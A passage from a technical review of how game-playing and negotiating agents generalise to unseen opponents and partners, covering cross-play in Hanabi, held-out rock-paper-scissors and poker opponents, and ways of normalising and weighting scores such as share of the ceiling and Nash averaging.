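Researchers now usually call this kind of test cross-play, and many report the difference between the self-play and cross-play averages instead of a proportion. The term usually still refers to the same test as in 2017. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, defines cross-play as pairing agents that share a training method and network architecture but have different seeds. Every partner is therefore a new agent from the same generator, and the test measures only how well agents handle that kind of new partner.

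A training method can pass such a test by making all its runs learn the same habits. In the lever game, the Other-Play method leads every agent to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out. Any two Other-Play agents coordinate perfectly, but neither earns anything with a partner who always pulls lever 3.

Something similar seems to happen in Hanabi. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, tested agents with partners from other runs of their own method and with 40 partners from four self-play methods. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning averaged 23.80 with partners from their own method and 3.80 with the 40 others. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 3.96 and 7.68, so they did better than the Off-Belief Learning agents with the 40 others, although having partners with similar training may have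 helped them. Hui and colleagues' own agents averaged 15.95 with the same 40 partners, which shows that cooperating with them was possible. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, had found a similar weakness and suggested that it arises because Off-Belief Learning steers every run towards one particular policy, which isn't guaranteed to work with any other. They called the usual test, with partners from the same method, intra-algorithm cross-play, and testing with partners from other methods inter-algorithm cross-play.

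Human partners differ even more from the partners an agent trained with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports that a self-play Hanabi agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but 9.15 with 20 human players.

Smaller changes to the method may not matter. The eleven versions of Other-Play that passed Wolski and colleagues' filter differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of hidden layers. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, so changing these details made an agent no harder to work with than changing its seed. The result covers one game and one method. Wolski and colleagues also warn against counting every pairing as separate evidence. Eight agents make 28 pairs, but each agent appears in seven of them, so one weak agent affects a quarter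 of the results.

Some agents perform almost as well in cross-play as in self-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving agents by self-play from five seeds and found that they succeeded about as often with each other as with copies of themselves. This rules out habits peculiar to one seed, but all five agents could still share habits that other drivers don't have.

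### Whether a broad enough pool would suffice

If an agent overfits because it trained with too few opponents, a natural response is to train it with many more. One might argue that once the pool is varied enough, doing well against it is sufficient proof that the agent can handle opponents it has not met. Hui and colleagues write that a training population covering every potential partner strategy would in principle solve the problem.

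Even tiny games have too many strategies to cover one by one. In three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a program that makes no random choices has an opening move, a second move for each of the opponent's 3 possible first moves, and a third move for each of the 9 possible pairs of opponent moves. With 3 options for each of these 13 moves, there are 3¹³ possible programs, or about 1.6 million. A fourth round raises the number to 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹.

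For each opponent the agent will later meet, the training pool needs to contain either that opponent or one that looks similar during play and calls for a similar response. The agent must also practise against the pool opponent often enough to learn the response. Similarity is hard to guarantee, because an opponent may behave exactly like a familiar one until well into the match. In a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock for 500 rounds and then switches to scissors looks just like one that always plays rock until the switch. The only direct way to check whether a pool is broad enough is to test the agent on opponents from outside it, so a broad pool cannot replace that test.

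Larger pools of training partners help up to a point. In five-player Hanabi, Hui and colleagues varied the pool size and tested the agents with partners produced by other methods. With their own training method, the average score rose from 6.18 with 2 training partners to 11.35 with 5. It was 11.39 with 8 and 9.10 with 15. Two other methods also did best with 8, but results varied enough between runs that the decline at 15 is uncertain. If there is a decline, it may be because each partner in a larger pool gets a smaller share of the training.

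A large set of training partners can also have little variety. When Hui and colleagues removed the part of their method that makes partners behave differently, the partners came to choose the same action in almost every situation. The agent scored well with all of them in training but poorly with new partners.

An agent can memorise its training opponents even when they differ greatly from one another. Suppose an agent trains at 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 100 programs that make no random choices, gaining a point for each win and losing one for each loss. It always opens with the same five moves, and each program answers with a different sequence. The agent could use those five rounds to identify the program, then win the other 995 with moves it has memorised for that program. Even if it loses all five opening rounds, it scores 990 points out of a possible 1,000. A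 second agent that works out each opponent's habits from scratch might need 50 rounds to do so, and would score 900 if it lost them all. The first agent scores higher in training, but it has no memorised moves for a 101st program.

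## Testing on held-out and randomly drawn opponents

To expose memorised answers, researchers can keep some opponents out of training and measure the agent's score against them. A well-documented example uses the 43 contest programs in the 2023 rock-paper-scissors benchmark from Lanctot and colleagues.

### The contest programs

Contestants wrote 25 of the 43 programs, mostly independently of each other. The other 18 were seed programs from the first contest, many of them very simple. This makes the pool more varied than in many experiments, where a single training method or team produces every opponent.

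The learning agent was a neural network with a memory, trained with IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It played each 1,000-round match against a randomly chosen program. When it trained on all 43 programs, it averaged about 220 points a match. The researchers then trained it on 33 programs and tested it on the ten they had left out, repeating this with 50 different sets of ten. It averaged 120 to 130 points against the left-out programs.

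The agent lost almost half its score, but some of what it had learned still generalized. The uniform mixture averages 0 against the 43 programs. Among the standard reinforcement-learning agents that trained only against another copy of the same learner, the best averaged 18.

The gap of 90 to 100 points is approximate because the two scores come from different agents, one trained on all 43 programs and the other on 33. The paper does not give the second agent's score against its own 33 training opponents.

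Repeating the test 50 times matters because an agent can win many of the available points from a few very weak programs. Five of the 43 programs lose an average of more than 340 points a match to the population. A random set of ten contains none of these five about a quarter of the time and three or more about 7% of the time, so a single split could make the same agent look much worse or much better. Some held-out programs were also closely related to programs used in training, which may have raised the held-out score. Greenberg, for example, extends the program that won the first contest.

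Lanctot and colleagues also trained the network on a second task, naming the program it was facing. Left-out programs are not on the list of names, so the task has no right answer when the agent is tested against them. Training on it still raised the score against left-out programs by 11 to 16 points a match, depending on how long the agent had trained. This closed between a tenth and a sixth of the gap. The task probably helped because the network has to detect a program's habits to name it, and left-out programs can share those habits.

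### Predicting a stranger's next move

To beat a new program, an agent has to predict its moves. Lanctot and colleagues tested prediction separately. They trained a network to predict the next move in games among 30 of the programs, then tested it on games that involved the other 13. They did this for ten different splits. The network's input did not identify the programs. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

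| | Opponent from the training set | New opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program from the training set | 69.14% | 67.35% |
| Predicting a new program | 57.80% | 55.65% |

The network predicted moves much better than chance even when both programs were new, so the contest programs share patterns of play that a learner can pick up from one group and recognise in another. Replacing the program whose moves it was predicting with a new one lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while replacing only the opponent lowered it by about 2. The opponent has a small effect because many of the programs react to it, so a new opponent can make a familiar program play in unfamiliar ways.

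### Agents that never trained on the pool

Some agents with no training on the 33 programs did better than agents trained on them to prepare for the other ten. One was a contextual regret minimiser, which starts every match with no information about its opponent. In its simplest form, it keeps a running tally of how well each move would have done so far and favours the moves with the best record. Four versions of this method averaged between 48 and 67 points against the 43 programs.

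A more elaborate form keeps nine tallies, one for each pair of moves possible in the previous round, so it can learn, for instance, that its opponent tends to play paper after losing with rock. With this form, the same four methods averaged 165 to 178 points. Tracking the previous two rounds takes 81 tallies and left the averages in a similar range, 171 to 175, presumably because each tally then covers fewer rounds.

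These agents scored higher than the IMPALA agent, which earned 120 to 130 against left-out programs. The comparison is reasonable because, over 50 splits, the left-out programs should be a fair sample of all 43. Knowing the last round roughly tripled the average score, which shows that noticing patterns helps against this pool.

Language models also did well. Lanctot and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a written record of the match. It predicted the opponent's next move and played the move that beats it, averaging 201 points with no training on the game. However, about two-thirds of its total came from matches against six weak programs, and it lost on average to 15 of the 43 programs.

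In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) used all 43 contest programs only for testing. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write rock-paper-scissors programs to beat a mixture of its own earlier ones. In the best version, the model revised any program that was losing. The resulting mixture averaged 159.8 points against the contest programs, compared with 50.5 for a version with a much more powerful search and −108.9 for a neural network trained through the same kind of loop. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs gradually drop out of the training mixture, so a strong search learns to resist strong opponents but gets little practice at exploiting weak ones.

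"Unseen" has a narrower meaning for language models, because the contest programs have been public for over twenty years and a model may have encountered their code or descriptions of them before playing any matches. The results show that no training on this pool was necessary, but not that the programs were new to the model.

### Large gaps and small ones

Recent studies in other games found gaps of very different sizes. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program for a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three boats. Each system tests the new programs in matches and keeps the better ones. After 400 rounds of rewriting, the resulting programs played 20 games against each of five training opponents and five held-out ones. All ten opponents were fixed, and at least nine were hand-written.

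The table shows average win rates over three runs. Three of the seen rates follow from the published overall and unseen rates.

| System | Language model | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.743 | 0.617 | 0.126 |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.776 | 0.530 | 0.246 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.780 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.523 | 0.335 | 0.188 |
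| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.688 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.452 | 0.262 | 0.190 |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve had the highest win rate against training opponents but won only about a third of its games against new ones. FAMOU did slightly worse against the training opponents but far better against the new ones. Both systems faced the same five new opponents, so the difficulty of those opponents cannot explain the difference between the two systems.

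Switching ShinkaEvolve from Gemini to DeepSeek raised its win rate by 26 percentage points against the training opponents but by less than one point against unseen opponents. Four of the five training opponents were also the programs that the language model started from, so the search may have found ways to exploit the details of their code.

A small gap is not a good result in itself, because an agent can have one simply by learning little. ShinkaEvolve with Gemini had a smaller gap than FAMOU with Gemini because it had learned less, and it lost far more games to new opponents.

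Unlike the other two systems, FAMOU adds its own best programs to the training pool, gives more weight to the opponent it finds hardest, and rechecks promising programs over 20 games against each opponent instead of three. Li and colleagues suggest that the growing pool reduced overfitting. When they removed one feature at a time, removing the extra games lowered the overall score most. However, they ran each variant only once and did not report separate scores for seen and unseen opponents, so it is unclear which feature narrowed the gap.

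The gap was much smaller in *Loyal Agents* (2026). Huang, Chen and colleagues trained small language models to get a good result for a user in negotiations and disputes without revealing private facts, such as the highest rent the user would pay. The opponent is another language model, which reads the agent's reply and tries to infer those facts. Leakage is the share of the private information that the opponent recovers, with more weight on the more damaging facts.

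The agents trained only against a fixed Qwen3.5 model. The researchers then tested them against Claude Haiku 4.5, which these agents had never met.

| Agent | Leakage to Qwen3.5 | Leakage to Claude Haiku 4.5 | Share of the reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.74% → 14.32% | 54.13% → 16.58% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.03% → 3.67% | 33.53% → 6.02% | 82.5% |

Each reduction compares an agent's results against the same opponent before and after training, which controls for differences in how well the two opponents extract information. The benefit to the user carried over to the new opponent less evenly. For Qwen3-4B, training raised the task success score by 6.4 points with the familiar opponent and by 3.2 with the new one. For Llama, the gain was larger with the new opponent.

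The reverse experiment was less encouraging. A Qwen3-4B agent trained against Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked 37.28% to Qwen3.5, while agents trained against Qwen3.5 leaked an average of 19.04%. In another variant, the researchers removed the opponent from training and had a judge check replies directly against the list of private facts. That agent leaked 41.63%, so by this measure training against Haiku was only slightly better than training with no opponent. Both results come from single runs. Huang and colleagues do not report how the Haiku-trained agent did against Haiku, so the gap between its performance on seen and unseen opponents is unknown.

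### Held-out poker opponents from one formula

Caen and colleagues tested their Leduc agent, StratFormer, on 12 held-out opponents. They made these opponents by distorting equilibrium play with the same formula they used for the 50 training opponents. The 12 cover six kinds of bias, each in a mild and a strong form.

StratFormer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. At each decision it receives 25 numbers, 15 of which describe how often the opponent has folded, called and raised so far, overall and in four more specific situations. In the first phase of training, the agent plays the equilibrium policy and learns to predict the opponent's actions. In the second phase, it learns to move from equilibrium play towards the best response. The target for its policy is a weighted blend of the two, and the weight on equilibrium play is

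λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds (a unit of stake) per hand. The agent learns the pure best response to any opponent with an exploitability of at least 0.40. Against opponents closer to equilibrium, where a mistaken deviation could cost more than a correct one would earn, it stays nearer to safe play.

The table lists each opponent's best-response ceiling and StratFormer's gain, which is how much more it won per hand than the equilibrium policy did with the same cards.

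| Opponent's bias | Mild: ceiling | Mild: gain | Strong: ceiling | Strong: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls too often | 0.23 | −0.171 | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Folds too often | 0.34 | −0.021 | 0.48 | +0.084 |
| Raises wildly | 0.46 | +0.173 | 1.26 | +0.821 |
| Rarely raises | 0.15 | −0.058 | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Plays many hands and raises often | 0.25 | −0.020 | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Plays few hands and mostly calls | 0.33 | +0.071 | 0.53 | +0.046 |

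The average gain was 0.106, though most of it came from one opponent, the strong version of the wild raiser. StratFormer gained against all six strongly biased opponents but did worse than the equilibrium policy against four of the six mildly biased ones.

StratFormer had its worst results against players who call too often. Bluffing less and betting good hands beats such players, yet StratFormer lost money to the mild version and won almost nothing from the strong one. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffs too much against opponents who rarely fold. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain these results, since training covered the same formula at every strength. The agent may have done just as badly against similar opponents in training, but the paper gives no scores against the 50 training opponents, so readers can't compare its results against seen and unseen opponents.

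### When the opponent matters less

An agent could achieve StratFormer's gains or the small gap in *Loyal Agents* without being very good at reading unfamiliar opponents. In *Loyal Agents*, a reply that leaves out the user's budget hides it from any reader, whether Qwen or Claude. StratFormer has to adjust to its opponent, but the formula changes how often players fold, call and raise, and the agent receives those frequencies as inputs. The test opponents therefore differ from the training opponents in ways the agent was built to measure.

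If an agent's best behaviour hardly depends on the opponent, as in the apple-gathering game of the previous section, memorising the training opponents does little harm.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, proposed a way to measure how much the opponent matters, which they call the Level of Influence. Suppose Alice has a fixed policy φ and plays many games against Bob, who uses one of several policies θ. For each of Bob's policies, the researchers record the distribution of Alice's rewards, R, and compare it with her distribution over all of them. The measure averages these differences:

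LoI = Σ P(φ) Σ P(θ) × D[ P(R | θ, φ) ‖ P(R | φ) ]

The first sum runs over Alice's policies and the second over Bob's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The Level of Influence is therefore zero if Alice's rewards are the same whichever policy Bob uses. It is highest when Bob's policy could be identified from Alice's reward alone.

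A high value does not always mean that Alice needs to adapt. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, she would earn very different rewards against always-scissors and the program that plays 20/20/60, but rock is the best response to both.

### Whether broader training pools help

Chen and colleagues tested whether variety in training helps more when the opponent has more influence. They used four games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players move around a map, collect tokens and then meet to play for points. Each game had four maps. Some agents trained only by self-play, and others trained in groups of three or five parallel runs that supplied one another's opponents. The researchers then tested the agents against four fixed opponents, each saved at a different point in a separate self-play run.

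Larger training groups raised scores on average in every game and map, but by very different amounts. In Chicken, each step up in group size (from one to three, then to five) added 4.93 points on average on the large open map and only 0.08 on a map of the same size with obstacles. Within each game, the improvement was closely correlated with the Level of Influence, with coefficients from 0.86 to 0.99. Each coefficient is based on only four maps, and a correlation of 0.86 or stronger, in either direction, would appear by chance about one time in seven. Chance is less likely to produce such a strong positive correlation in all four games.

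Chen and colleagues found that broader training raised scores with new opponents, but they do not report scores against training opponents, so their results do not show whether broader training also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of score. Jing, Li and colleagues, in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (2025), measured both kinds in a chase game, a food-gathering game and Overcooked. They also compared training pools of 30 opponents produced in different ways. One pool consisted of hand-written programs, another came from 30 separate self-play runs, and a third came from a process designed to produce opponents of varied strength and style. This process encouraged different styles by rewarding opponents that were easy to tell apart by their behaviour.

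Agents that trained on the varied pool generally did best against new opponents, which suggests that the variety of opponents matters as well as their number. Scores against new opponents also generally rose when the researchers increased the size of this pool from 6 to 42 opponents, but in the chase game some training methods did worse with larger pools. The larger pools came from longer runs of the generating process, so they probably also contained stronger opponents.

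The study included a control agent that imitated good play without using any information about its opponent. Most of the agents designed to model opponents did better than the control against the training opponents, but several often did worse than it against new ones. This suggests that their models of the training opponents were misleading when the opponents changed. One method, which used a transformer to process the record of the opponent's recent play, did better than the control against both training and new opponents.

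### Acting at random and drawn at random

A designer can generate a new opponent for every match, which is the limiting case of a broad pool. The agent then never meets the same opponent twice, so it can't rely on memorising individual opponents. If the test opponents come from the same generator, the agent's training and test scores will be the same on average. What the test shows depends on the kind of opponent the generator produces.

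An opponent that acts at random is different from one whose policy is drawn at random. The unbeatable uniform mixture and the easily beaten program that plays 20/20/60 both act at random, but each uses the same policy in every match.

A policy drawn at random before a match can still be deterministic during it. For example, a designer could randomly fill in a table with one fixed move for the opening round and one for each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent that remembers what the opponent did in each situation needs to see each entry only once. It would lose at most 10 of the 1,000 rounds and win the rest, for a score of at least 980.

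Drawing mixtures at random produces a very different pool. Suppose the designer breaks a stick of length 1 at two random points and uses the lengths of the three pieces as the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, r, p and s. This makes every possible mixture equally likely. The three moves earn the following average payoffs against a mixture:

rock: s − p  paper: r − s  scissors: p − r

The best response earns the largest of the three. To find its average over the whole pool, let a, b and c be the probabilities from largest to smallest. They are distributed like the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at two uniformly random points, so their averages are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18.

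The natural choice is the move that beats the opponent's most common move. Half the time, this move loses only to the opponent's rarest move, so it earns a − c, which averages 11/18 − 2/18 = 9/18. No other move can do better in these cases.

In the other half of cases, the reply loses to the opponent's second most common move and earns only a − b, an average of 6/18. Sometimes it is better to play the move that beats the second most common one, which earns b − c. This happens in a third of these cases and adds an average of 1/6 when it does, which raises the overall average by 1/18 to 7/18. Combining the two halves gives

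½ × 9/18 + ½ × 7/18 = 4/9

The best-response ceiling for this pool is therefore 4/9 of a point a round, or about 444 points a match.

An agent can get very close to this ceiling by counting the opponent's moves. Each move is independent of the ones before it, so their order contains no information. After n rounds, the best estimate of the probability of a move is (k + 1)/(n + 3), where k is the number of times the opponent has played it. A frequency counter that plays whichever move would have done best against the counts so far therefore makes the best possible choice in every round. It averages 0.25 points in the second round, 0.39 in the eleventh and about 440 over a whole match. No agent can average more against this pool without knowing the mixture in advance.

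The same frequency counter loses to one of the contest programs that repeats rock, paper, scissors. After the first rock, the counter plays paper, which ties with the program's paper. Rock and paper now have equal counts, so paper still has the highest expected score, and the counter plays it again and loses to scissors. All three counts are then level, and if the counter breaks the tie at random, it averages 0 in the next round. The cycle repeats, and the counter loses about 333 points over a match in which an agent that detected the pattern could win nearly 1,000.

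Another contest program, which always plays the move that beats its opponent's most frequent one, shows how much the choice of pool matters. It would earn close to 417 points a match against randomly drawn mixtures, but Lanctot and colleagues measured an average of −342 against the contest programs. A high score against new mixtures shows that an agent can estimate three probabilities, but not that it can detect when an opponent's moves depend on earlier ones.

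Some published pools consist largely of such opponents. *Loyal Agents* and the capture-the-flag study avoid this problem because their games are more complex, but the rock-paper-scissors library in *Observer, Not Player* (2025) does not. Of its 19 strategies, 16 are fixed mixtures, including three that each play a single move, and only the other three react to the previous round. The best response to the 16 mixtures earns an average of 0.42 points a round, and a frequency counter would soon earn nearly as much. The paper labels most of the mixtures "dynamic", although their probabilities never change.

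*From Player to Master* (2026) takes more care to make its held-out opponents test adaptation. These opponents keep the general aim of the training strategies but change what triggers a switch in play, or the stage of the match at which the opponent reveals its strategy. For example, a training opponent might change its move after two losses in a row, and a held-out one after two ties. An agent that had memorised the first trigger would have to notice that it no longer applied. The researchers also played all the strategies against each other and rated them with Elo, the system used for chess players, to check that the training and held-out opponents covered a similar range of difficulty.

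## Comparing scores when one pool is easier to beat than another

The seen-unseen gap is the difference between an agent's average winnings against familiar opponents and against new ones, and one group may be easier to beat than the other. If the new opponents make bigger mistakes, an agent can win as much from them as from familiar ones and still play worse against them. Murgoci and colleagues tested the poker agent AlphaExploitem on all three kinds of opponent. It is a good case to study because they also published how much each opponent could have lost.

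### AlphaExploitem and its opponents

AlphaExploitem extends AlphaHoldem, a 2022 poker program that uses no information from earlier hands. The new agent also receives a record of the session's completed hands, including both players' actions and any cards shown. One part of its network condenses each past hand into a short list of numbers, and another combines these lists into a summary of the session. The agent bases each action on this summary, its own cards, any public card and the betting in the current hand.

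Its training games come from three sources. The first is a league of its strongest earlier versions, eight in Kuhn poker and five in Leduc Hold'em. A new version enters the league if it has a higher Elo rating than the weakest member. The second is a set of hand-written opponents with obvious flaws. The third is a store of other earlier versions, up to 25 in Leduc, whose mistakes are less predictable than those of the hand-written opponents. The researchers repeated the training with eight random seeds.

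In Leduc, the eight hand-written training opponents include a "maniac" that bets or raises 95% of the time, a "calling station" that only checks or calls, and a player that picks legal actions at random. Some of the twelve held-out opponents are milder versions of these, such as a maniac that raises 75% of the time. Others are stranger, such as one that usually bets after the public card when it has nothing and usually checks when it has a pair, the reverse of normal play.

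Kuhn poker has seven opponents in each pool. The held-out seven include the player that switches between wild betting and constant folding, and one that plays an equilibrium policy with probabilities rounded to two decimal places.

In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won an average of 1.10 per hand from the training opponents and 1.16 from the held-out ones, so these figures show no drop against unseen opponents. Hiding its record of past hands roughly halved both scores. It came close to breaking even against a computed equilibrium policy.

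### Dividing by what was available

The held-out opponents were also easier to win money from. The best response to each opponent wins an average of 1.53 per hand across the eight training opponents and 1.92 across the twelve held-out ones. AlphaExploitem won about 72% of that maximum against the training pool and about 60% against the held-out pool.

The equilibrium policy provides a second reference point. It wins 0.407 per hand from the training pool and 0.535 from the held-out pool, because flawed opponents lose money even to safe play. What an agent can gain by exploiting them is the room between the equilibrium policy's winnings and the ceiling. If R is the agent's score, E the equilibrium policy's score and C the ceiling, the share of this room that the agent takes is

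(R − E) / (C − E)

For the training pool, this is (1.10 − 0.407) / (1.525 − 0.407), or about 62%. For the held-out pool, it is (1.16 − 0.535) / (1.920 − 0.535), or about 45%.

| | Leduc, training | Leduc, held-out | Kuhn, training | Kuhn, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's score per hand | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Equilibrium policy's score | 0.407 | 0.535 | 0.079 | 0.038 |
| Mean ceiling | 1.525 | 1.920 | 0.406 | 0.203 |
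| Share of the ceiling | 72% | 60% | 94% | 49% |
| Share of the room above equilibrium | 62% | 45% | 92% | 37% |

The paper does not report these percentages, but they can be calculated from its published scores and tables. It gives some figures in chips and others in big blinds, and treats the two as the same unit. If the agent's scores needed converting, both Leduc shares of the ceiling would change by the same factor, so the held-out share would still be about a sixth lower than the training share.

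The percentages are also ratios of means, which give more weight to opponents from whom an agent can win more. Suppose an agent wins 2.4 of a possible 3.0 from one opponent and 0.1 of a possible 0.5 from another. The ratio of means is 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%, while the mean of the two ratios, 80% and 20%, is 50%. Murgoci and colleagues plot the mean of the ratios, so their curves may not match the percentages in the table.

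### The Kuhn scores

In Kuhn poker, raw scores exaggerate the gap between training and held-out opponents, whereas in Leduc they hide it. The agent's average in Kuhn falls by nearly three-quarters, from 0.38 against training opponents to 0.10 against held-out ones. But the most an agent could win from the held-out opponents is only half as much, so the agent's share of that ceiling falls by about half, from 94% to 49%.

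The held-out Kuhn ceiling is probably too low because of the opponent that switches styles, whose ceiling the paper lists as 0.333. The ceiling is 0.250 against its wild style and 1.000 against its folding style. The opponent spends equal time on each, so a player who knew when it would switch could win an average of 0.625. The listed 0.333 is what a best response earns against a different opponent, one that never switches and always bets with the average of the two styles' probabilities. The equilibrium policy's score against the switching opponent, 0.0722, is correctly the mean of its scores against the two styles.

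Replacing 0.333 with 0.625 raises the mean held-out ceiling from 0.203 to 0.245. The agent's share of the ceiling falls to 41% and its share of the room above equilibrium to 30%, so the correction makes the gap larger.

### Two readings of the same result

Murgoci and colleagues observe that the agent's Leduc scores on the two pools rose together throughout training. They conclude that it learned features of whole classes of opponents, not just how to recognise individual ones. They note that in Kuhn the held-out score looks flat during training, but the share of the ceiling, averaged over opponents, keeps rising.

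Much of this reading still holds after normalisation. AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as the equilibrium policy from Leduc opponents it had never met, so it did exploit them. But the raw scores do not support the stronger claim that it exploited them as well as it exploited familiar opponents. The held-out pool's mean ceiling was 26% higher than the training pool's, and the equilibrium policy won 32% more from it, but AlphaExploitem won only 5% more.

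A lower share does not prove that unfamiliarity was the cause, because the best reply to some opponents may simply be harder to find. The ceiling measures only how much a perfect reply would win. An opponent that bets its worst hands and checks its best ones has the highest ceiling in either Leduc pool, 3.208, but a player has to see some of that opponent's cards before it can interpret the bets. The agent might have taken a smaller share from such opponents even after training against them.

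The equilibrium policy provides a partial check because it never trained against either pool. In Leduc, it wins 27% of the ceiling against the training opponents and 28% against the held-out ones. Relative to the ceiling, the two pools are therefore about equally hard for a player that does not adapt, though they might not be for one that does. A better control would be a version of the agent that trained only in the league and so never played either pool in training. The paper reports that this version scores roughly 0.5 per hand on the Leduc training pool, but shows its held-out score only in a graph. Swapping the pools would be an even more direct test. If an agent trained on the twelve also won a smaller share of the ceiling against the eight, the difficulty of the twelve could not be the whole explanation.

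### Choosing a yardstick

The raw score is the right measure if the goal is to win chips from opponents like those in the pool. It then doesn't matter whether an agent wins through skill or because its opponents are careless. Raw scores are also often enough for comparing two agents against the same opponents, since the highest possible score against each opponent is the same for both agents.

The share of the ceiling measures how close the agent comes to a player who knew the opponent's policy in advance. A learner is unlikely to reach 100%, because it has to play some hands before it can tell which opponent it is facing. The share above equilibrium measures only how much of the extra profit from exploitation the agent collected. It suits an agent whose designers could have used safe play instead.

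The two shares can differ widely. Against the Leduc training pool, the league-only agent takes about a third of the ceiling but about 8% of the room above equilibrium, because the equilibrium policy would have earned most of what the agent won. In Kuhn, the agent wins about 0.03 per hand from the training pool, less than the equilibrium policy's 0.079, so its share of the room above equilibrium is negative.

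Poker researchers have long used these two reference points. Southey and colleagues generated random Leduc opponents, replaced them every 200 hands and plotted each program's winnings alongside those of the best response and the equilibrium policy. The best response is an upper bound on a program's winnings, but the equilibrium policy is not a lower bound, even though they described both curves as bounds. A program that misreads its opponent can win less than the equilibrium policy, as StratFormer did against several mildly biased opponents.

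In cooperative games, the highest possible score depends on the partner's ability. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by dividing an agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner. Suppose an agent scores 60 with a weak partner and 90 with an expert. If the best responses score 80 and 160, the agent achieved 75% of what was possible with the weak partner but only 56% with the expert. By this measure, existing training methods did worse in Overcooked with more skilled partners than with less skilled ones.

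An exact best response is rarely available outside small games, so Wang and colleagues train a separate agent for each partner and use its score as the ceiling. If that agent has not learned the best possible response, the ceiling is too low and the tested agent's share of it is too high. The measure can still show large differences between agents. In a simulated football drill, an agent trained by self-play averaged 0.20 of the ceiling with new partners, while agents from six other training methods averaged between 0.66 and 0.81.

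### Opponents close to equilibrium

Fractions are misleading when an opponent's ceiling is close to zero. The rounded-equilibrium opponent in Kuhn poker has a ceiling of 0.001 chips per hand. An agent that loses only 0.005 chips per hand to it would have a share of −500%, which would badly distort an average with six ordinary shares.

Luck makes the problem worse. Every hand of Kuhn poker ends with a gain or loss of at least 1 chip, so the average over n hands has a standard error of roughly 1/√n chips or more. Measuring a share of a 0.001-chip ceiling to within ten percentage points requires a standard error of 0.0001 chips, which takes at least 100 million hands. Murgoci and colleagues therefore leave this opponent out of their averages.

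Leaving out the near-equilibrium opponent could hide a weakness, because an agent that over-adapts may lose heavily to a nearly perfect player. The ratio of means includes this opponent and remains stable, since a ceiling of 0.001 adds almost nothing to the total. Another solution is to subtract instead of dividing. The shortfall C − R, which game theorists call regret, is how much more the agent could have won per hand. In Leduc, it averages 0.43 against the training pool and 0.76 against the held-out pool. In Kuhn, it averages 0.03 and 0.10, or 0.14 with the corrected ceiling. The shortfall stays small and meaningful against a near-equilibrium opponent, but it is measured in chips, so it is hard to compare between games.

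*ZSC-Eval* uses an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This reduces the effect of a few extreme fractions. But an agent that fails completely with a fifth of its partners could get the same average as one that only does poorly with them. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of results as well.

### How the choice of opponents moves an average

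Even after normalising each score, an evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give each opponent. Removing the two most exploitable of the twelve held-out Leduc opponents would lower the mean ceiling from 1.92 to 1.67. There is no principled list of flawed poker players, so a pool's average partly reflects how many examples of each flaw its designers happened to write.

Near-duplicates are a common cause of this problem. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three agents whose average scores on three tasks are 86, 85 and 84. Adding a fourth task that is almost a copy of the third changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking even though the added task tests almost nothing new.

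Adding copies of an agent can also distort Elo ratings. In another of their examples, agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have the same rating. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating by 63 points and raises B's by 63. *From Player to Master* used Elo to compare the difficulty of its training and held-out strategies, so groups of similar strategies could have distorted that comparison.

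Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe the same weakness in public rankings of language models, where many users may submit similar questions. In their simulation, developers who kept maximising Elo ended up with models that specialised in whichever skill the questions tested most often.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a weighted average, called Nash averaging, in which copies of an opponent share the weight that one would get. The weights come from a game in which one player picks an agent to maximise the score and the other picks an opponent to minimise it. Both may randomise. Each opponent's weight is the probability that the second player picks it at equilibrium.

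Suppose three agents each play two opponents, a wild raiser and a player who calls too often. The scores are shares of the ceiling.

| Agent | Raiser | Caller | Plain average | Plain average with a second caller | Nash average, with one caller or two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

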